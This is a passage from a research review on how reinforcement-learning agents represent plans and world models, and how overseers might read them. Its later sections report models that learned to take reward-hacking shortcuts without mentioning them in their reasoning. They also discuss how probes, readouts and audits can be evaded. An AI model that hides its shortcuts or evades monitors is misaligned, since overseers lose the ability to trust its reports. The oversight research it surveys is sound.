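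*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with MuZero agents trained on two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. The experiments compared the rewards that the learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions produced. The errors grew with sequence length, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

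This matters for planning because a search can't identify a better policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value. MuZero normally guides its search with a policy prior, a network that suggests likely moves. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated the value of distant positions with random moves inside the model, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same search worked much better when it used the environment's true rules instead of the learned model. The policy prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts fairly well.

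The way networks learn explains much of this. A network always produces a prediction, even for an untried action that a table could leave blank. Suppose an agent takes action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time. An error of 0.02 on A adds about 0.02 to the average training error, while an error of 1 on B adds only 0.01. Correcting the small error therefore lowers the average more than correcting the large one.

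More varied experience can reduce these errors in a one-step model, whereas even a perfectly accurate SR describes only its own policy. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tested the effect of varied experience using two sets of robot data that shared 200 expert demonstrations. One set added 1,000 attempts by the final version of the robot's policy, and the other added 1,000 by an earlier version whose behavior was more varied. With the same network and amount of data, the model trained on the more varied attempts made better predictions at every horizon on both tasks.

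A high score doesn't show that an agent has an accurate one-step model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three recent systems on simple control tasks. They fed each model's predictions back into it to predict further ahead, then compared the results with the model's encoding of what actually happened. Two of the systems could solve the tasks from images even though their predictions were poor.

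The researchers removed the reward, value and policy networks from one of these, TD-MPC2, and planned with the dynamics model alone. When the model had learned from images, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so the other networks had been compensating for the dynamics model's errors. The evaluation used random actions, which may have made the models look worse than they were on familiar behaviour. But versions that received exact positions and velocities predicted better in the same evaluation, so unfamiliar actions can't fully explain the errors.

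### Training an agent to predict further ahead

An agent can also learn from making predictions without using them to plan. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, built an agent with an encoder that turns images into a code z, a network that uses z to estimate the value of each action, and a separate prediction network. They trained the prediction network's output τ to satisfy

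τ(zₜ, aₜ) ≈ zₜ₊₁ + γτ(zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁).

The agent learns to predict only the next code when γ = 0, but with a higher γ it learns successor features, using its own codes as the features. A second objective pushes the codes of randomly chosen states apart, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every state the same code.

The agent first learned to reach a goal in an eight-by-eight grid. Fang and Stachenfeld then froze the encoder, moved the goal and retrained only the value network. Agents with longer prediction horizons learned the new goal faster. Their internal representations captured the overall layout of the grid, while those learned through one-step prediction tended to preserve only the local layout. The agents gathered their training data by moving at random, so their predictions didn't favour routes to the first goal. An agent trained while heading for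 that goal might have benefited less from a longer horizon.

Fang and Stachenfeld compare the prediction network to the hippocampus, the encoder to the visual cortex and the value network to the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. As the agent learned, activity in its prediction network changed in ways that resembled hippocampal recordings. Fang and Stachenfeld suggest that the hippocampus may help other regions form useful representations, besides any role it has in planning.

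The agent demonstrates that the idea can work, although the resemblance doesn't show that the brain learns this way. The agent also shows why finding a predictive map is not enough to establish planning. Its value network uses the encoder's code but not the prediction network, so removing the prediction network after training would not change the agent's choices.

### Exploring and seeking reward

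*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of experience by keeping the network, objective and maze the same and changing only how often the agent pursued a reward. The maze was a branching tree with 127 nodes and water at one end point. The agent predicted the next node and the chance of a reward there. While exploring, it favoured the actions it expected to be most informative. At each exploratory step, it had a probability p of switching to reward-seeking, which lasted until it reached the water. It then had to explore for at least seven steps.

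Agents with a lower p learned the maze's transitions faster and more accurately. But agents that only explored didn't reach the water quickly, because they had no reason to return to it. Agents reached it fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05, or an average of 20 to 40 exploratory steps before each switch, in addition to the seven compulsory ones. With a higher p, agents often followed an incomplete map of rewards and rarely saw the places that would have corrected it.

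Exploration also changed the network's internal geometry. In exploratory agents, the codes for successive steps followed the depth of the maze more closely, formed smoother paths and separated inward from outward movement more clearly. The taxi networks showed a similar difference, since training on random walks produced a better street map than training on shortest paths. The cause is clearer for the maze agents because they differed only in their behaviour. The orderly geometry is consistent with either form of storage.

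Shilova and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the recorded paths of mice in a maze with this layout. Networks trained on paths that covered the maze more evenly learned more orderly codes. Nobody controlled how the mice explored, so this is only an association. The study also included no brain recordings, and the mice may have learned something different from what the networks learned from their paths.

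### Building a map from separate steps

*Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories* (He, Daigle and Bashivan, 2026) introduces the Episodic Spatial World Model (ESWM). It stores unconnected memories of single steps, so exploration doesn't have to form one continuous journey. Each memory contains a starting state, an action and an end state. A transformer reads all the memories and fills in the missing part of a step that isn't among them. Every training example used a new arrangement of states, so the network couldn't memorise one map in its weights and had to learn to combine memories.

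Suppose the memories show that, on a square grid, going north from A leads to B, east from B leads to C, and south from C leads to D. The network can then infer that going east from A leads to D, unless there is a wall between them. The main tests used hexagonal grids and often gave the network just enough memories to connect every location, which is 18 steps for 19 locations. A transformer version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which stores general spatial rules in its weights, failed when the walls varied between environments.

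To plan, the agent used the network to predict where each action would lead, then repeated this from the predicted states until it found the goal. It reached the goal in 96.8% of trials, usually by a nearly optimal path. After the researchers added walls, the agent detected when a step didn't lead where it had predicted. It deleted the outdated memories, explored to replace them and planned again.

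| Agent | Success after new walls |
|---|---|
| ESWM | 93% |
| Episodic Planning Network, trained to navigate using memories | 72% |
| Agent trained on the original environment | 56% |

The result shows that storing steps separately is useful, because the agent can correct a few memories without retraining the network. But none of the agents in this comparison used an SR with replay, which could also have adapted. The new walls also resembled those in the network's training, so the test doesn't show how well the network would handle an unfamiliar kind of change.

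Although ESWM stores only single steps, its activations form a map of the whole environment. Distances along paths in the activations closely matched those in the environment (R² = 0.89), and new walls produced gaps in the map. The network had to learn to build a map but not to plan with it, because He, Daigle and Bashivan wrote the search procedure themselves.

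## Sokoban agents that learned to plan without a built-in model

An agent can also learn to search from reward alone. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so some moves can't be undone. For example, a player who pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target has lost the level, because the box can't be moved out.

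Some mistakes even look like progress. Suppose the entrance to a corridor is a target, with a box beside it. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the player from entering the corridor, where another box may still need moving. To avoid this, an agent has to foresee how a push will affect the game many moves later.

### A network shaped like the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each keeping 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using a convolution kernel, which is a set of learned weights that is the same for every square. The network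 runs through all three layers three times before each move.

The agent trained for 250 million moves. It lost a little reward with every move, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level. Nobody gave it the rules of the game, and unlike MuZero, it has no separate model to search. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. On harder levels, it did better if the researchers made it stand still for a few turns first, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

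### Reading the plan

The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square. For each square they defined two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded whole games and then labelled the earlier positions.

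They then trained linear probes to predict these values from a layer's activations, using either the 32 numbers for the square or those for the three-by-three patch around it. Baseline probes received the same part of the board instead of the activations. The table shows scores at the best layer, where 1 is perfect. Scores are averaged over the five values so that a probe can't do well by always predicting "never".

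| Concept | Activations, one square | Board, one square | Activations, 3×3 patch | Board, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next entry | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a square's contents are a poor predictor of what will happen there. The small gain from adding neighbouring activations is more informative. It means the network has already gathered the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored the result at that square.

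Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent plans by time, with a separate code for each action up to ten moves ahead. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they could read a whole layer. The agent therefore seems to organise its plan by place, not by time as in Jensen and colleagues' model of prefrontal cortex.

### How plans form and change

When the researchers drew the decoded box pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a level, only fragments of these routes appeared. Some grew forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, often several at a time, until they met. This is bidirectional search, which saves time because the search from each end covers only part of the route.

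The agent also revised its plans. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, but a few updates later they followed a longer route that worked. In other levels, two boxes were heading for the same target until the agent redirected one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent planned a way round it. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall. In five published examples, it switched to the new short cut three times and kept to its old route twice. These levels were handmade to display particular kinds of planning, so they can't show how often the agent revises a plan.

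Timing provides more systematic evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with the blocked-corridor trap described above and varied the length of the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two forced pauses when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. These results fit a search that works backward from the far end better than they fit a stored SR, which the agent could use immediately.

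### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the decoded plans control behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the edits used random vectors of similar size.

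| Edited layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Much of the success in changing the agent's path came from marking the short route as "never". Without that part of the edit, success fell sharply for the agent's path and less for the box's route. Steering the agent away from one path is weaker evidence of planning than getting it to form a different one.

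A further experiment avoids this problem. It used 200 corridor levels that the agent couldn't solve without extra time. The researchers edited only the entrance to the corridor, adding the vector for the agent stepping inside. The edit was highly successful at layer 2, where it made the agent push the nearby box out of the way instead of onto the target. The researchers didn't edit the box's own square, so the agent must have adjusted the rest of its plan to fit their change.

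### The circuit step by step

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of another network with the same design, trained for 2 billion moves. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store future moves, and they call these path channels. For instance, a box-right channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Anyone who knows the channel labels can read the plan without training a probe.

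Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 6. In a simplified version of the circuit, kernels that read the image of the board first activate the box-right channel at square 1 and at square 5, one push from the target. In each round, a forward kernel then copies activity one square to the right and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. After one round, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active. The second round adds square 3 and completes the route. The forward kernel alone would take four rounds. The real network has several channels for each direction, spread over its layers, which lets a plan grow by more than one square per move.

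Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets routes turn corners. These kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight for as long as they can. Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative values that stop a route from growing past them.

Negative values also let the network abandon a failed branch. The kernels that extend a plan spread both negative and positive activity, so a negative value at a wall travels back along the route that led there and erases it. In one level, the search from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value travelled back to the junction, and the search took the other exit. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near that wall to be positive, the plan ran through the wall.

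They repeated this edit at many points in 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. In channels for moves more than about ten steps away, the edit kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85% of cases. It did so in 49% of cases in channels for nearer moves, where negative values also have other functions.

If two routes for a box both remain open, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the strongest stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active. Channels for moves far in the future don't suppress each other this way, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and, much later, another box down from the same square. The box routes feed into channels for the agent's own path, and a final set of channels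 picks out the move at the agent's current square.

Two experiments confirm that the agent relies on the path channels. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%. In the second experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, while edits based on probes worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time. They attribute the lower success of the probe-based edits to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

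Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. But the account leaves 21 channels unlabelled and doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes to the board that shouldn't matter can also change the plan.

### Single steps in the weights, predictions in the activations

The extension kernels encode what a single push does, so they form part of a transition model with labelled actions. The same kernel applies at every square, like the action weights of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, so the kernels are general rules rather than a list of edges. The Sokoban agent gets the exceptions, such as walls, from the image of the board. Together, the rules and the image function as a transition graph for the current level.

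The decoded plan is more like a predictive map than an explicit graph. It describes the current state by where the agent and the boxes will go during the rest of the level, and it depends on the agent's policy. It resembles one row of the successor representation, but with directions instead of expected visit counts.

The resemblance is limited because the activations don't shrink with distance as discounted visits do. Taufeeque and colleagues inserted two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. It normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, and nothing in the path channels appears to measure length.

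The agent also has no stored matrix M, since every level has a new board. It computes its predictions afresh from single steps, like the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues. But that network takes the animal's policy as given, whereas the Sokoban circuit compares possible routes and discards the ones that fail. The circuit therefore works out the agent's actions and their consequences at the same time.

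One experiment supports this comparison. On boards much larger than those used in training, the Sokoban network's plans faded before they were complete, and it failed zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. Strengthening its feedback, by multiplying its memory-update kernels by 1.2, extended its plans and let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 without further training. Stronger feedback would also extend the other network's predictions immediately. A network that relied on stored long-run predictions would have had to learn new ones for the larger boards.

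This agent, trained by reward, shows the same split between decoding and storage. Its activations hold something like a predictive map, while its weights hold single steps.

The agent provides less evidence about memory. It sees the whole board before every move and never has to remember a layout, so adding a wall changed only what it saw. An agent that had to learn one maze and navigate it from memory might store the layout as either a predictive map or an explicit graph.

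### How much the grid helps

The plans in these networks are unusually easy to find. The activations for a square sit at the matching position in the network, so the researchers knew where to look, and a probe with 160 weights was enough to find the plans. Each update mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, and boxes also move from one square to the next. The taxi network has no such layout, because no part of its residual stream corresponds to a particular intersection.

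Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar plans in a network without recurrent connections. The plan for the boxes was clearest around the tenth of the network's 24 blocks, and the plan for the agent's own path around the sixteenth. But this network also keeps a grid of activations, so the result doesn't show what would happen without one.

Even with a grid, researchers still have to guess which concept to probe for. When Bush and colleagues trained an agent of the original design on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food and avoids ghosts, they found little evidence that it encoded its path for the rest of the game. Probes did better at predicting which squares it would visit in the next 16 moves. Ghosts make the distant future hard to predict, so only a shorter plan may be useful in this game.

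Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide a check on how hard the plans are to find. They gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published findings and web access. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of 11 findings. They did best at decoding future moves and missed the bidirectional search. Other AI research systems recovered at most 19.2%, apparently because they chose unsuitable probe targets early on. The language models may have seen the 2025 paper during training, which would have made the task easier.

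The move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, also shows signs of learned look-ahead, though its architecture is different. It is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so its activations are still organized by square, but attention can link any two squares directly. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network represents moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the probe for the seventh was not very accurate. The network also considers alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the other.

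Even a correct readout of a network's plan may not predict its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network ranked the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and disrupting those representations lowered the probability of the winning move. But its last layers increasingly favoured safe play over attacks and sacrifices, and steering the network away from that preference led it to solve 71.7% of these puzzles. An overseer who read the plan from the middle layers would have predicted the wrong move, so interventions like those of Bush and colleagues have to be repeated for each new network.

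## What each form lets an overseer see of a plan

An overseer who has found a plan inside an agent still has to judge whether the plan is safe. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a warehouse robot will enter an area where people are working. If the robot stores an SR, the overseer can look up an estimate. If it stores a transition graph, the overseer also needs the robot's plan, because the graph shows every route the robot could take but not which one it will choose.

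### Looking up a forbidden state

If the forbidden area is state f, the overseer can read the robot's expected discounted visits to it from the single entry M(s, f), without simulating anything. If the forbidden area spans several states, the overseer can add their entries. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the successor measure, a relative of the SR that gives the discounted probability of reaching any chosen set of states.

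The number is easy to read but hard to interpret, because it combines how likely a visit is, how soon it will happen and how often the robot will return. The table shows four quite different risks.

| What the robot will do | M(s, f) with γ = 0.9 | M(s, f) with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly visit f once, after 11 steps | 0.314 | 0.895 |
| Visit f on the next step with a 35% chance, otherwise never | 0.315 | 0.347 |
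| Enter f on the next step with a 3.5% chance and stay there | 0.315 | 3.465 |
| Certainly visit f once, after 44 steps | 0.010 | 0.643 |

With γ = 0.9, the first three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. An alarm set at 0.05 would also miss the robot that is certain to enter the area after 44 steps. Dividing M(s, f) by M(f, f) removes the effect of repeat visits and lowers the third entry to 0.0315. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) points out that discounting commits an SR to one time scale, while realistic problems occur at many. To separate likelihood from delay, the overseer needs either a second SR with a different γ or a very accurate M, from which they could recover T and recalculate for any γ.

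A row of the SR also leaves out the order of events. Suppose a software agent should delete a file only after someone approves. Half the time it asks for approval, and half the time it waits. A safe agent deletes the file after approval and stops after waiting, while an unsafe one does the reverse. The starting row is the same for both, with 0.45 each for approval and waiting and 0.405 each for deletion and stopping. To tell them apart, the overseer has to look at the row for approval, where the entry for deletion is 0.9 for the safe agent and 0 for the unsafe one.

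Outdated entries are more dangerous because they can hide a risk completely. Suppose state 6 is forbidden in the two chains. After the routes are rewired, an overseer who reads the outdated row for state 1 finds a 0 for state 6, although the agent would reach that state in two steps.

The same thing can happen when only the rewards change. In the version with a choice at state 0, an agent that compares neighbouring states will head for state 6 once the large reward moves there. But its row for state 0 still describes the old policy, so an overseer would read 0 for the forbidden state when the correct entry is 0.729.

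### Checking a plan step by step

With a transition graph and a decoded plan, the overseer can follow the robot's route and see where each step might lead. If the plan is to turn right at a wet junction, the graph might show a 5% chance of sliding into the forbidden area. The overseer can look up what would happen if the robot turned left, or remove the edge for the right turn and work out the next-best route. Making the same edit inside the robot's network would test whether the robot plans with that edge. Researchers have similarly edited Sokoban agents' plans and changed the agents' behaviour.

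If the graph is complete and a search along all the edges from the robot's position never reaches f, no policy can take the robot there. A zero in the SR only means that the robot won't reach f under its current policy.

In a small environment, the calculations take little compute. With 1,000 states and at most four exits from each, about 400,000 multiplications give the expected discounted visits to f from every starting state, to within 0.0003 at γ = 0.9. The SR saves the overseer more work in large environments, where following every possible outcome would take too long.

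| What the overseer wants to know | Transition graph and decoded plan | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent reach f? | Follow the plan | Read one entry |
| How likely is it, and when? | Gives each separately | Combines them in one number |
| What happens first? | Read the plan in order | Compare several rows |
| What if it takes another action? | Look up that action's edge | Needs a row for each action, and assumes the old policy afterwards |
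| Could any policy reach f? | Search the graph | Can't tell |
| What if one route changes? | Change one edge and plan again | Update the row of every state that leads there |

The graph and plan are therefore better for examining a decision closely, while the SR works best as a quick warning that something needs a closer look. But the graph's advantage depends on the overseer reading the plan correctly, and a plan shows where an agent is going but not necessarily its goal.

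### Recovering single steps from an agent's choices

An overseer may recover single-step transitions without access to the agent's weights. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Their proof includes an algorithm that recovers the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) from the agent's choices.

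They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Finally, it must be possible to get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible mistakes, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, which are among the things an overseer would most like to foresee.

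The agent also has to be competent. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a door and then opening it, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time.

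The algorithm gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Suppose the overseer wants to know how often pushing a sticky door opens it. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most r times in ten pushes, or if it presses a green button and the door then opens more than r times. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The table shows the choices of a perfect agent if each push has a 70% chance of opening the door.

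| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The agent switches from green to red when r reaches 7, so the probability of the door opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The overseer only needs to see which button the agent would press, so nobody has to push the door. Asking about more pushes narrows the range.

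An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an even chance (P = 0.5) with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 100 and 0.024 when n = 1,000. An agent with δ = 0.9 can fail far more often, but its error is still at most 0.071 when n = 1,000. Competence at very long goals therefore requires accurate knowledge, even if the agent often fails.

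The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, the error limit for n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. The overseer couldn't tell whether the agent knew about the risk or treated it as zero.

The researchers tried a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The method can therefore work for agents that are competent on average, at least in a very small environment.

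The result excludes short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. Suppose pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling. A short-sighted agent will push whether the chances are 90% and 40% or 2% and 1%, so its choice doesn't reveal either probability. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at such goals even if its choices put no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

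The theorem shows that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy of an agent that meets the conditions, but it doesn't show how the agent stores them. The agent might have a labelled graph, an SR over state-action pairs, or weights that produce the right choices in some less orderly way. It can't rely only on an ordinary SR, which has no action labels. Richens and colleagues also say that their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses its knowledge to plan.

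The probabilities in the theorem are those of the real environment, but an overseer may be more interested in the agent's mistaken beliefs. The same algorithm can recover those beliefs if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. An agent that recognised the questions and deliberately chose badly would meet neither this condition nor the theorem's.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. Randomness makes the estimate less precise, but the overseer can still recover the probabilities if δ is below one half. With δ = 0.2, an agent has to choose an option more than half the time once that option's chance of success exceeds 62.5%. At r = 8 in the door example, it would have to press red at least 76%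 of the time. The overseer can still find the switch by asking repeatedly. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

### Agents that know only part of their environment

Even these weaker conditions are demanding. A robot may know the main corridors well but know little about the storeroom. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a wide class of imperfect agents will fail any fixed standard of competence if the goals are long enough. Small errors compound, so an agent that achieves 95% of the best possible performance on each of 50 independent sub-goals achieves only about 8% of it on the whole sequence.

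They therefore test one transition at a time. Their goals resemble the either-or questions about the door, and the best possible chance of achieving them depends only on the transition in question. If the agent's choices are consistent with a low δ on these goals, the algorithm certifies the transition. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

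This limit shrinks faster than the original one as n grows, but part of it remains however large n becomes. The table compares the two limits for P = 0.5 and n = 100.

| δ | Original limit | Limit for a certified transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.092 |

The new limit is much tighter than the original for very competent agents, but slightly looser when δ is 0.2. In the researchers' example at n = 100, the new limit was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original.

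To certify a transition, the overseer must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or past records. The test is therefore useful only for auditing what an agent knows about an environment the overseer already understands. It also can't distinguish whether an agent chose badly because it had the wrong probability or because it planned poorly with the right one.

An overseer who wrongly assumes that an agent is competent can infer the wrong map. If a robot keeps driving into a wall, the overseer could explain its behaviour by supposing that the wall isn't there. Lu and colleagues proved that an overseer can always construct a false environment in which an incompetent agent appears competent. They argue that overseers need some outside check on the transitions they recover.

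In a maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Certification identified places where the agent's plans worked. However, the agent planned with an explicit one-step model that the researchers had built from random walks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a trained network.

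### When written reasoning stops revealing shortcuts

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is often the easiest way to see their plans. Training can make this text less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report an example from Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

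Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

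This was a small training run, not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, an ability that could also help a model leave things out.

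Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a mistake similar to Google's in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) Penalising only the final answer may not prevent the problem. In toy environments, lukemarks, a researcher on the AI Alignment Forum, found that penalising a model for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in its final answer also removed mentions of it from the reasoning.

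These results make it more important to have a second source of information inside the network, though it doesn't have to be a map. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it. Such a probe can warn an overseer about a shortcut, but a decoded plan could show which later steps depend on it. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected the signal, the model might learn to avoid producing the signal while still taking the shortcut, so overseers should keep some probes out of training.

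### How internal readouts can fail

A probe may miss a plan because researchers trained it to look for the wrong thing, so finding no route to a forbidden state is weak evidence of safety unless the probe has found such routes in similar cases. Errors also build up over a long plan. If a probe reads each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a whole 20-step plan correctly only 36% of the time. Reading a single SR entry avoids this problem, but the overseer may then need a measurement precise enough to distinguish 0.010 from 0.

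An accurate map may also influence behaviour less than an overseer expects. The taxi network had an accurate street map and still produced impossible routes. Even if a causal intervention shows that a system uses its map in familiar situations, the system may use it less reliably in unusual ones, where the taxi network made most of its errors.

Scale is a more serious obstacle. Large language models lack the grid of activations that makes Sokoban plans easy to find, and many of their tasks have no fixed list of states. Researchers could read the taxi network's street map without a grid, but they already knew every intersection and could label thousands of routes. An overseer of an agent that manages email and files would first have to decide which differences between situations matter.

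With successor features, an overseer could estimate how many files the agent will delete without listing every situation in which it might delete one. The estimate would still depend on the agent's policy, and it would still combine how likely deletions are with how soon they would happen. To check individual steps, the overseer would need a more detailed description of the situation.

Either-or questions don't avoid the problem, because the overseer has to name the states in each goal. The overseer can also need a great many of them. Even in the Manhattan graph, where every intersection already has a label, asking 100 questions about each of the 9,846 streets would take almost a million questions.

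## Detecting an agent's goals from its internal map

A robot heading for a charging station and a robot heading for the storeroom behind it may follow the same plan for most of the journey. To tell them apart early, an overseer has to know what each robot values as well as where it is going. The SR looks well suited to this because it keeps what an agent expects (M) separate from what it values (r), and the two are combined only in the equation V = M r.

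### Recovering rewards from values

An overseer who can decode both the values and the SR can run that equation backwards. Since M⁻¹ = I − γT,

r = M⁻¹V = V − γTV.

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward. In the two chains, V(1) = 8.1, V(3) = 9 and V(5) = 10. State 1 leads to state 3, so r(1) = 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. State 3 leads to state 5, so r(3) = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The run ends at state 5, so r(5) = V(5) = 10. The calculation identifies state 5 as the goal, even though states 1 and 3 also have high values.

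The overseer can estimate T by watching where the agent goes, without finding it inside the agent, so the method could work even for an agent that stores only values. But the method fails if the agent's map is out of date. After the routes in the two chains change, an SR agent correctly values state 3 at 0.9 and state 4 at 9, but it still values state 1 at 8.1 and state 2 at 0.81. An overseer who uses the new routes would calculate r(1) = 8.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.29 and r(2) = 0.81 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.29. The agent would seem to be drawn to state 1 and to avoid state 2, but only because it hasn't updated two rows of its map. To get the correct rewards, the overseer needs to multiply the same values by the inverse of the agent's own M, including its outdated rows.

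The decoded values also have to be accurate, because the formula subtracts one large number from another. If a probe decodes each value to within 5%, the error in r(1) can reach 0.81, nearly as large as the real reward of 1 at state 6.

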